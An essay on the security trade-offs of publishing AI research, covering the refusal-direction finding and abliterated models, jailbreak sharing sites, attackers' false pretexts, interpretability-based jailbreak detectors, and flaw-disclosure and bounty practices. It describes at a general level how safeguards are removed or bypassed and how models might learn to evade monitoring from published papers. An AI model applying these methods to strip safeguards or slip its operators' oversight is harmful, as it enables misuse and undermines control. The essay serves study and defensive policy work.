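An interpretability finding is harder to classify than a jailbreak, because knowing how a model works internally can help people detect misuse, repair bad behavior or remove safeguards. Researchers who only want to understand a model may discover a way to attack it. The clearest example is a 2024 finding about why language models refuse requests.

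### One direction for refusal

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. A "direction" is a pattern in those numbers that can be stronger or weaker. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one direction largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models. Suppressing it made the models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests, such as one for a list of five books about machine learning.

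The team did not claim to know what the direction represents, and warned that the result might not hold for future models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found that 11 kinds of refusal had distinct directions, but that adjusting these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The 2024 result therefore oversimplifies how models refuse, but it was accurate enough for people to use it to remove refusals.

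The project came out of a training program for AI safety researchers, so a publication rule for defense-funded work would not have covered it.

### From a preview to thousands of models

In April 2024 the team posted a preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, with a demonstration readers could run. By May 11 a follow-up post had applied the result to an AI agent built on Meta's Llama 3. Hobbyists turned the result into abliteration, a way of permanently editing a model, and shared the edited models on Hugging Face, the main website for open-weight models. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that the site listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

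In November 2025, a free program called Heretic reduced abliteration to a single command, and much of the growth followed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted models altered by any method and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. People made about 89 originals a month before Heretic and about 338 a month afterward. In November, Heretic's users made 132 originals and everyone else made about 106, slightly more than the earlier average, so the tool seems to have added to other production instead of replacing it. These counts are approximate because an AI model sorted the entries and nobody measured its accuracy.

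The refusal result had been public for about a year and a half before Heretic appeared. Making the method convenient may have led to more altered models than publishing the idea did. If the team had withheld its demonstration in 2024, hobbyists might have started later, but skilled readers could have rebuilt it from the paper.

Downloads are harder to interpret. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 43.1 million downloads across 8,608 collections of model files that appeared to have weakened safeguards. A single popular unaltered model had 38.4 million. One person can download a model many times, and the search terms included "roleplay", so some of the models may never have had safeguards removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models, but its list includes mainstream releases such as Mistral-7B, which raise the average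 number of downloads per model. Neither total isolates the effect of the refusal paper.

Removing the original files does little to limit access once other people have copied them. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies remained elsewhere.

### What the paper added

In the preview, Arditi and colleagues argued that publication introduced no new risk. People could already undo safety training cheaply by training a model further on harmful examples, and developers had released versions of the same models without safety training. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a large Llama model for under $200. Arditi and colleagues also hoped that showing how fragile the safeguards were would inform decisions about releasing more powerful open-weight models.

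Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, had assumed that anyone who really wanted an unrestricted model would retrain one. He later commented on the preview, "I was wrong on that one—there was real demand!" He thought people had adopted the new method because it was easier and cheaper than retraining, and because others had written good software and tutorials. He still believed uncensored models would have been available anyway and that the paper's effect on research mattered more. By his count, about 5,000 models had "abliterated" in their names, but only three had more than 100,000 downloads.

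Nanda could be right on both points. Uncensored models existed before the paper, but an easier method can attract people who would not have bothered with a harder one. Researchers who argue that attackers can already do something should therefore compare how much work it takes before and after publication.

The extra harm is uncertain. In Sokhansanj's tests, the 20 altered models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered ones. But a model that complies with a request may not be able to carry it out well. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which this kind of editing raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

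Altered models also have legitimate uses. According to Michigan Public, security researchers can use them, and police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. The download counts do not show how many people had legitimate purposes and how many wanted to do harm.

### Defenses that used the same finding

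The refusal result also showed defenders what they needed to protect. Young describes a defense that trained a Llama 3 model against this kind of editing and cut the attack's success rate from 53% to 10%. Another defense spread the refusal signal across more of the model's answer, so that editing reduced refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models. A third used decoys to misdirect the attack software Heretic, cutting its success rate on a Llama 3 model from 88.7% to 18%.

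These results do not show that the defenses would withstand attacks adapted to them. An abliteration attack succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against some older defenses designed to stop harmful retraining, compared with 99% without them.

Young also found that newer open-weight models were not consistently harder to strip of refusals than their predecessors. He edited five pairs of older and newer models, then sent each model 972 harmful prompts. After edits based on the refusal direction, the newer model in each pair refused between 1 percentage point less often and 37 points more often than the older one. With a method that did not rely on a direction, the range was from 26 points less often to 34 points more often. He ran this last method only once per model and limited the search for each edit, so a patient attacker might do better.

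Better training could make refusals harder to remove. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) found that they were easiest to remove from models trained only to refuse, while safety measures earlier in training gave partial resistance. If the refusal team had warned developers privately and waited to publish, the delay could have protected future models but not those already downloaded.

### The Army-funded detector

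A model can answer a harmful request even when its internal activity marks the request as harmful. Kumar and Ahuja cite a study that found this in 90% of successful jailbreaks. A defender who can read that activity may therefore be able to stop attacks that get past the model's refusal training.

Kadali and Papalexakis built their detector on such signals. They used tensor decomposition to reduce recordings of each layer's activity to 20 underlying patterns, and trained a simple classifier to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. For each new prompt, the classifier estimates the chance of a jailbreak at each layer, and the system skips any layer where the estimate is above 70%.

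The system stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks when it skipped whole layers, but only 61 when it skipped just the attention components, which let a model relate different parts of a text to one another. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got past the stronger version gave the model a persona and reinforced it throughout the prompt. The researchers counted garbled or truncated output as a successful defense, so some of the 78 may have been malfunctions rather than clear refusals. The jailbreaks in the training data also came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would stop unfamiliar attacks.

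The Army-funded system disrupted 6% of ordinary answers. At a service with a million harmless requests a day, that rate would spoil 60,000 answers daily. Anthropic's newer filter flagged only 0.05% of real requests. The Army-funded method is useful evidence that jailbreaks leave an internal signal, but its error rate means it is not yet a practical safeguard for a large service.

Kadali and Papalexakis needed to test the detector on a model without working safeguards, so that any improvement would come from their method. They used an abliterated Llama model that an individual developer had posted online. Their defensive study therefore depended on the public refusal result. If the Army had kept their study secret, it would have withheld a possible defense while the attack remained available. Their account of which jailbreaks the system missed may help attackers, but anyone who wants to use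 or improve the detector needs the same information.

### Would open research speed up AI?

The refusal result raised concerns about misuse, but an earlier debate was about whether interpretability would help companies build more capable AI too quickly. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) discussed research that tries to explain in detail how a neural network computes its answers. They argued that making AI safe would need many people, including newcomers who cannot see private drafts. Publishing also exposes mistakes to criticism and gives researchers the credit they need to find jobs and funding.

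Their main worry was that an insight could improve a model directly, inspire a new design, or give developers tools that sped up their experiments. They knew of no insight that had directly improved a model, but two papers on more capable models had cited Anthropic's work on "induction heads", a mechanism that helps models continue patterns, as a core motivation. They expected the danger to grow as interpretability became more useful, because a tool that explained a model well enough to make it safe would probably also show developers how to improve it.

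Hobbhahn and Chan proposed matching the audience to the risk. Researchers would first share a fundamental insight with a few trusted people, but could publish lower-risk work widely. Lower-risk work included methods for detecting a particular concept and further examples of known mechanisms.

Some people replied that even this was too cautious. A commenter on the essay wrote that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so publication helps the smaller field catch up. Another argued that interpretability depends on practical tools, which improve when thousands of people use and fix them. Kumar and Ahuja's later study, which had Navy support, fits this argument because it used public collections of labeled internal features for Google's and Meta's models.

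Others thought publication helped the larger field of capabilities research more, because its researchers have greater resources and stronger incentives to use new ideas. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favored a large community that would share findings internally and promise not to use them to advance capabilities, but he acknowledged that this would require more coordination than was realistic. When a commenter asked how closed sharing could work across organizations, one supporter had no good answer for how it could work for independent researchers.

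Nanda and the AI researcher Stephen Casper both suggested that it is often better not to do a project that is too dangerous to publish. But it is hard to predict which results will be dangerous. The refusal project, for example, began as a search for a detailed mechanism, and the single direction was a fallback idea that Nanda did not expect to be important.

### What later work changed

Hobbhahn and Chan did not include the removal of safeguards in their list of risks. Their scheme would probably have allowed wide publication of the refusal result, because that result does not show how to make a model more capable. A better scheme would add two criteria, whether people could use a finding to disable a safeguard and how easily they could turn it into a tool. Hobbhahn and Chan were right to warn that a few findings would have most of the impact, and that several harmless publications would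 not prove the next one safe.

There is some evidence for their original worry. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements to models. But it counts informal analysis as interpretability, so the improvements may owe little to the more systematic work that Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind. It also treats the improvements as a reason to do more interpretability, whereas Hobbhahn and Chan would see faster progress as a possible downside.

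Interpretability has also become more useful for security since 2023, when Hobbhahn and Chan thought it might still be too weak to matter. Anthropic's newer filter relies on it. A defense sponsor would want interpretability tools for its own systems. It might also welcome faster AI progress at home but object if a published paper helped a rival make the same progress.

### Published work as training data

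Companies may train future models on text that includes papers about evading oversight. A model could then learn how its operators monitor it and use that knowledge to escape their limits. Hobbhahn and Chan raised this possibility in 2023 but thought it mattered much less than the effect on capabilities. They also worried that developers would train models to pass published tests for deception, which could leave other forms of deception in place. Developers can filter such papers out of training data, and researchers can make this easier by adding a distinctive string of characters, often called a canary, to sensitive files. However, summaries and translations may leave out the canary, and a model with web access could find a paper after training. Hobbhahn and Chan expected no filter to be perfect, so they also suggested keeping some tests in reserve.

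A serious drawback of withholding the research is that outsiders cannot check safety claims based on it. A company could announce that its monitoring catches nearly every attempt at evasion, and nobody outside would know whether the test was too easy or the scoring was wrong. Researchers could publish their overall results, error rates and the kinds of failure they found, but share the test material and any evasion methods that work only with approved evaluators who are independent of both the developer and the defense sponsor. This would still exclude many capable critics, so restricting access is easier to justify for material that would help a model defeat a specific safeguard than for general findings about how monitoring fails.

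## What attackers have been seen to use

Known attackers who used AI mostly lied to a model about who they were, copied prompts from the internet, or used models that anyone can download. The evidence comes mainly from websites where people share jailbreaks, and from companies and governments that have caught attackers using AI. Opponents of open publication worry that criminals, spies and terrorists will take methods from research papers. None of the cases below has a known link to a paper, but investigators would often have no way to notice one.

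### Jailbreaks from hobbyists

The first popular jailbreaks came from ordinary users. From early 2023 to 2024, the website JailbreakChat collected universal jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes how users uploaded prompts, which the site listed after a brief check. Other users voted on whether the prompts worked, and the most popular appeared near the top, so a visitor could find a tested jailbreak without reading any research.

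Researchers collected jailbreak prompts from the same places. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) took 78 from the site, and *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) gathered 448 from several websites, the code-sharing service GitHub, and discussions on Reddit and Discord. The second study also asked 92 people to write their own jailbreaks, and many succeeded whether or not they knew much about language models.

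*Do Anything Now* (2023) found 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. In one Discord group about prompt writing, 67 of the 278 prompts collected were jailbreaks, compared with 24 of 654 in one Reddit forum. Over the year, sharing shifted from discussion groups to websites that collect prompts. Twenty-eight accounts refined their jailbreaks over more than 100 days.

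In 2023, many methods passed from hobbyists to researchers. Papers could still help attackers by sorting the hobbyists' prompts and measuring which worked best. The studies covered only what people posted openly, and most of those people were probably curious rather than dangerous.

### What companies caught

In January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* described attempts to jailbreak Google's Gemini model as basic. Attackers "copied and pasted publicly available prompts" with small changes to the final instruction, according to a passage quoted in Bitdefender's *Google Spotted Foreign Government Agents Using Gemini for Malicious Purposes*, and Gemini refused. Fortune (2025) reported that one group tried several such prompts to get code for flooding a website with traffic. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reported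 that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had misused Gemini without finding new techniques.

These failed attempts are the most direct evidence that attackers reuse published jailbreaks. But a "publicly available" prompt could have come from a forum, a code repository or the appendix of a paper, and it is unclear from Google's description which.

False pretexts were more common in later cases. The table draws on three editions of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025, February 2026 and May 2026) and one case each from OpenAI and Anthropic.

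| Who | Reported by | How they sought a model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Several groups | Google, January 2025 | Copied prompts |
| Russian-speaking criminals | OpenAI, October 2025 | Requests for harmless-looking parts of a program |
| A group linked to China | Google, November 2025 | False pretext: a hacking contest |
| Temp.Zagros, backed by Iran | Google, November 2025 | False pretext: a student project or article |
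| APT28, backed by Russia | Google, November 2025 | Open-weight model, probably reached with stolen access tokens |
| A group backed by China | Anthropic, November 2025 | False pretext: defensive testing, with the attack split into small tasks |
| APT31, based in China | Google, February 2026 | False pretext: a security researcher trying out a tool |
| Sellers of a service called Xanthorox | Google, February 2026 | Resold access to jailbroken commercial models |
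| UNC2814, a hacking group | Google, May 2026 | False pretext: a security expert |
| UNC5673, linked to China | Google, May 2026 | Pooled accounts, managed with public tools |

The contest case shows why a simple lie can work. Gemini refused when the group asked it to find weaknesses in a computer they had already broken into. The group then claimed to be in a hacking contest, got useful answers, and reused the story for later requests. Real contestants ask the same questions, so a company that blocked all such questions would also turn away students and security staff. Google strengthened its safeguards after finding the group.

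Malware used by the Russian spy group APT28 queried Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, for commands to list a computer's settings and copy documents. It then sent the results to the group. APT28 may not have needed a jailbreak, because each request looked much like routine office work. Google called this its first observation of malware querying a language model during a live operation.

Xanthorox is more troubling for supporters of publication. Its sellers advertised it as an independent AI model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones, so their customers did not need to know any jailbreaks. If one seller learns a method from a paper, many buyers can benefit without reading the paper. The cases in the table do not show whether this has happened.

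Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they include a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits. The only case involving Anthropic's strongest classes of model, Fable and Mythos, was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Better safeguards may explain this, but those models were also available for only part of the period.

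Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that "orchestration", rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. If that is right, the ability to make several AI tools work together contributes more to an attacker's success than a clever jailbreak does.

### Faster attacks with familiar methods

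Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24, 2026 that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. The agency's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes attackers using frameworks that let AI agents search for weaknesses and break into systems. These agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

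The agency was describing weaknesses in the victims' computers, so its finding is little evidence of how attackers get past an AI model's safeguards. Many attackers may not have faced any safeguards, because they used cheap open-weight models or bought access from illegal resellers. Some of those models could have been abliterated, which would mean the 2024 refusal paper contributed indirectly to the attacks. A victim examining a break-in would be unlikely to find any sign of abliteration.

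The attackers did benefit from published security work. They used frameworks that developers had built for red teaming. One of these frameworks, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. This is much better evidence of harm from releasing a finished tool than from publishing a paper. A defense agency that encourages researchers to release attack code, as DARPA did in its GARD program, should therefore examine the code more closely than the accompanying paper.

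### Tracing the Boko Haram report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (August 2026) cites a report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, was training its members to jailbreak AI models. The claim comes from "God has helped us, and so will AI", a study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy. The programme published it on July 10, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

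*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports 57 interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in northeastern Nigeria, held in summer 2025 and early 2026. The fuller account in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes AI training for selected members rather than for the whole group. Foreign operatives trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, including one session for about 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools and passed their questions up to commanders or specialist AI units.

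The trainers supplied laptops and taught commanders how to write prompts and get past refusals. Trained users switched accounts when a company blocked one, and asked the trainers for help when a model refused. They also disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects, according to Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*. Former members may not know where the trainers learned these techniques. Redacting a research paper would do little to stop this training if the trainers had worked out their pretexts themselves, but it might help if they were looking for new methods in published research.

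Several people independently described the same training, which is good evidence that it took place but weaker evidence of how much it achieved. Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks, but the study did not measure the improvement or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. It also did not test the techniques against the latest safeguards. Some of the advice went badly. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reported that one faction used AI to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles, and that 18 fighters died in training while eight made the jump.

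### How much the missing link means

Boko Haram and the attackers described by the NCSC bring the total to a dozen cases without a known link to a paper. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten attackers took a method from a paper and investigators recognized the source one time in five. The chance of finding no link in any of the dozen cases would then be about 78%. If half the attackers had used papers and investigators recognized half of those sources, the chance would be only about 3%.

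The record is therefore evidence against papers being attackers' main source of methods, as long as investigators are reasonably good at recognizing methods taken from papers. A substantial minority of attackers could still use them. Companies also choose which cases to publish, which weakens the evidence further. Anthropic states that its September cases are its most notable ones and not typical misuse.

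Companies also see only part of the misuse. Anthropic says on its *Threat Intelligence* page that it finds misuse through its own detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. An attacker who avoids those tools, or runs an open-weight model privately, may never appear in a report. In May 2026, Google found a previously unknown software exploit that criminals had probably developed with AI. The code had a tidy, textbook style and included an invented severity score. Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, so it could not learn from its own logs how they had got help from another model.

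Companies rarely publish the prompts they find, so outside researchers, who know the literature best, usually cannot compare them with attacks described in papers. A company's threat analysts may recognize a famous jailbreak but miss one from an obscure paper.

Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones. Attackers have little reason to study technical papers while lying about their job still works. As companies get better at spotting such lies, more attackers may turn to automated attacks from research. These often require many queries, and the risk of losing an account is one of the main obstacles to them. That risk would matter less to groups like those described in Google's May report, which pool accounts and register new ones automatically.

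### What would show that a paper caused harm

A convincing case that an attacker used a paper would need evidence of something specific to that paper. Role-play and false credentials are too common to count. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) describes an expert who searched real conversations and found a jailbreak that shared no long passage with known ones but used the same idea as one of them, getting the model to play a character. Matching the text would have missed this resemblance, and it would not show where the user got the idea. An unusual sequence of steps, a copied error, a fragment of the researchers' code, or a captured laptop containing the paper and the attacker's notes on it would be much stronger evidence.

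The method would also have to first appear in the company's logs after publication, or become much more common there afterward. To prove harm, investigators would still need to show that the method worked, that the attacker could not easily have got the same help another way, and that the answer contributed to a real attack. The last step may be the hardest, because a stolen password or a ruined laboratory experiment can have many causes.

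Observers can also mistake research for criminal activity. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, apparently the first ransomware to use a language model. It turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University. Finding the researchers' code in circulation would not have shown that anyone else had used it.

AI companies could answer part of the question without publishing any prompts. They could search their logs for methods from a list of papers, count how often each appeared before and after publication, and report how those counts compare with the counts for similar methods that researchers kept private. The automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 would be a good test, because its date is known and it worked against well-defended models. Software researchers made this kind of comparison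 using records of attacks on disclosed flaws, but AI companies hold most of the equivalent data.

Defense and intelligence agencies may hold the rest of the evidence, since they examine captured devices and question prisoners. An agency that wants to restrict a paper because it expects enemies to use it could first check whether they used earlier ones. It could report how many matches it found without revealing where.

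## How AI researchers disclose attacks now

Researchers who find a way to break an AI model have no common procedure for reporting it. Some warn every affected company and then publish the working prompts, while others warn nobody but withhold the prompts. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* noted that disclosure practices vary and argued that a more uniform norm would benefit the field.

### Six disclosure statements

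Six jailbreak papers from 2026 illustrate the range, though they are not a representative sample. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes how models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered harmful questions in cipher, which safety filters treat as gibberish. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines elements of several known jailbreaks. *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) covers attacks on image generators. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) reports tests of ten OpenAI models, done for the security company Adversa AI. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) presents a jailbreak that affected models from at least six developers, and *ADVERSA* (2026) presents an automated test of three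 leading models.

| Paper | Developers the researchers told | What they withheld, and who can get it | What the developers answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivasseau | Anthropic in April and May; OpenAI and Google in May | Code, until it no longer works | OpenAI replied within days, as did one Anthropic researcher at some point; Google did not reply |
| Wang and colleagues | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, on January 21 | Raw outputs, available to the paper's reviewers | No answer reported; the process was still open at submission |
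| Mukhopadhyay | The developers' safety teams, before submission | Most of the generated images, which would need controlled access | No confirmed fix |
| Polyakov and Kuznetsov | OpenAI, before publication | Full outputs, available on request for legitimate research | No answer reported |
| *Break Me If You Can* | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and DeepSeek; no date given | No prompts or code | No answer reported |
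| *ADVERSA* | None | Attack prompts and two test objectives, available on request | None sought |

Five of the six papers report a warning to companies, but only two give its date. Without a date, readers cannot tell whether a company had a day or six months to respond. *Break Me If You Can* prints every prompt word for word and includes the code. The warning therefore protected users only if the companies acted before publication, and the paper's disclosure statement does not mention whether they did.

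Rivasseau gives the fullest account of trying to reach the companies. Rivasseau emailed Anthropic's user-safety address twice, received no meaningful feedback, and found no other official way to report a jailbreak there. Rivasseau then wrote to individual safety researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers, and one promised to pass the report on. Rivasseau also sent two reports through Gemini's built-in feedback tool, but Google didn't reply. OpenAI had a working channel, and its support staff forwarded the findings to the teams responsible.

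Rivasseau had suggested a simple change of settings to Anthropic that would block the current version of the attack. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model with that change. Rivasseau would like to believe the report played a part, but acknowledges that developers were already moving in that direction. By June 5 the tested Gemini model was also giving less harmful detail, without any word from Google. A researcher who gets no answer cannot tell whether such a change is a deliberate fix, which makes it hard to know when publication is safe.

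ADVERSA's developer did not warn any company because the successful approaches, such as posing as an academic researcher, were already well known. That is a reasonable argument that attackers learn little from the paper, but a weaker one for not warning companies. A company may know that such pretexts sometimes work without knowing that one works immediately on its latest model. Four of the 15 test conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them on the first attempt. The developer also withheld the successful prompts but announced the release of the attack model that generated them, so withholding the prompts protects less than it appears to.

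Wang and colleagues' partial release has a similar weakness. They replaced the harmful requests in their attack templates with blanks, but an attacker already has a harmful request in mind, and the released material includes a set of such requests and a quick-start program. They also withheld the raw outputs, which keeps some dangerous answers from circulating but does little to stop someone from producing new ones.

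Polyakov and Kuznetsov argue that keeping their attack secret would achieve little, because anyone with ordinary access to a model can carry it out. But an attack that is easy to use may still be hard to discover, and publishing one that takes no skill helps more people misuse it, which is a reason to wait for a fix. OpenAI may already have had suitable defenses, since six of its ten models resisted every attempt in one round of tests.

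### Papers with government funding

Government-funded researchers do not follow a consistent practice either. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026), funded in part by DARPA and NSF, leaves out runnable attack scripts and redacts sensitive prompts. It presents these limits as the researchers' own effort to reduce harm. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026), which received Canadian government money, omits its successful prompts. The Chinese-funded *TAO-Attack* released its code in full. None of the three papers mentions a warning to developers in its ethics or impact statement.

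One possible reason is that a warning seems less useful for open-weight models, the only kind Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested. But developers could still improve the next versions, and companies that host the models could add filters.

The DARPA-funded researchers were already more cautious than the Chinese-funded ones, so a US rule requiring redaction would have changed little. A requirement to notify developers would have changed more.

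### When a flaw belongs to nobody

A company's response to a reported attack can depend on whether it sees the problem as its own. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes an attack on AI coding agents that trust material from repositories an attacker controls. Google responded to the disclosure by filing a bug and promising to report what its product team decided. GitHub, which hosts such repositories, ruled the report out of scope because the risk came from the agents' behavior and nobody had bypassed GitHub's own controls. GitHub's reasoning is fair as far as its own site is concerned, but it leaves the makers of many different agents to deal with the same weakness separately.

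Companies may also respond differently to a second report. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to extract the hidden reasoning that commercial models produce before they answer. Another researcher, Green, had reported the underlying flaw in May 2026 and said the companies acknowledged no security implications. The later team scanned public datasets and extracted 182 passwords and other credentials and 367 pieces of personal information. It then told the model companies, as well as Microsoft and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. All the model companies acknowledged the report, and the attack stopped working.

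The leaked passwords may have made the danger harder to dismiss, although the order of events does not prove that the second report caused the fix. If it did, researchers have an incentive to demonstrate serious harm before they report a flaw. Gathering that evidence can expose private data, so the team did it in an isolated environment.

### The official channels

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that individual researchers are not to blame for most of this inconsistency. Both have direct experience and an interest in the outcome, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to companies and Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They wrote in August 2026 that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

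Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounty programs that pay people for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the program without the company's express consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, completions, findings and communications. A researcher who refuses to sign has no safe official way to report this kind of jailbreak.

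These terms can also prevent researchers from warning other companies. If a universal jailbreak works on models from both OpenAI and Google, a researcher who reports it to OpenAI's program may not be free to tell Google, so the attack could remain unpatched there. Anthropic has since opened a less restrictive channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but it does not cover weapons.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs or have no such program. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a general safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply after sending that address a universal jailbreak and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

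Even researchers with good contacts have little control over what companies do after an attack is disclosed to them. Gleave reports that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes, and do not guarantee that they will act. The companies also grade bounty submissions themselves, often by criteria that participants cannot see. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to give a successful attack a low grade.

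### The companies' reasons

Google says vulnerability programs are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. One let them mark an answer as unsafe but gave no confirmation of receipt. The other was a legal complaint form with no promise of action. Neither had a place to explain how a jailbreak worked.

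They also dispute that repairs must take so long, since developers can block some families of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They are right about some attacks, but Anthropic's filters were still vulnerable to the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack three months after its announcement. Slow repairs are a good reason for a flexible embargo but not for refusing detailed reports, because a company cannot begin a long repair until it knows about the problem.

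Confidentiality terms are better justified, because if a participant posts a working jailbreak before the company has blocked it, others can use it to get dangerous information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object that the terms continue after the fix. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty program, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that capable testers may already be staying away, and quote one commenter on OpenAI's biology program who thought signing was "a lot to ask". They add that many people who find jailbreaks post them on social media instead.

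Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from answering jailbreak reports. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. This shows that OpenAI worried about liability, but it does not show that any company ignored a jailbreak report for that reason, since an understaffed safety team could also leave reports unanswered.

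### Limited embargoes and a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose confidentiality terms under which harmful outputs and complete prompts would stay private, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or an agreed period had passed. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected developers during the embargo. This would restore something close to the older practice in software security, with complete prompts kept private because a jailbreak prompt may remain dangerous after a partial repair.

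Each company would also publish its criteria for a severe jailbreak, in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Researchers could appeal to an independent expert. Company leaders could overrule the expert, but they would have to include the decision in published statistics. Anthropic and several partners have already drafted a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. A public scale for biological weapons would need careful wording, because a detailed list of the most serious answers could guide attackers toward the most valuable questions.

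In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, verify them and notify all the affected companies at once. It would set a limited embargo, help researchers publish afterward and pay rewards from a fund financed by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long repairs took. Theories of disclosure depend on repair times, and these figures would provide much of the evidence on them.

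A clearinghouse would create new risks. A collection of working jailbreaks for several companies' models would attract spies and criminals, and developers that pay for the rewards might try to influence the grades. A standard embargo would work better for attacks on hosted models than for attacks on open-weight ones.

### FLARE-AI

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a shared reporting system before the current dispute began. It called for standard report forms, legal protection for responsible researchers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to everyone affected. In July 2026, a group of researchers released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that does part of this work.

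In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 existing reporting systems and collected feedback from 49 experts at 32 organizations. They found that researchers often did not know where to report a flaw or what to include, and that the companies and groups that received reports rarely shared them. Their reporting tool asks a few questions to classify the flaw, then asks for the information needed to assess it. It produces a standard, machine-readable report that the researcher can send to several recipients. It also gives guidance on material that may be illegal to possess regardless of intent.

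Researchers can report attacks to CERT/CC, the long-established clearinghouse for software flaws. Specialists there and on a related AI incident team review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the specialists can also publish a notice and give the flaw a CVE number. Rivasseau notes that jailbreaks usually do not get CVE numbers. A shared number would help a hospital that runs several AI products find out whether a known attack affects any of them.

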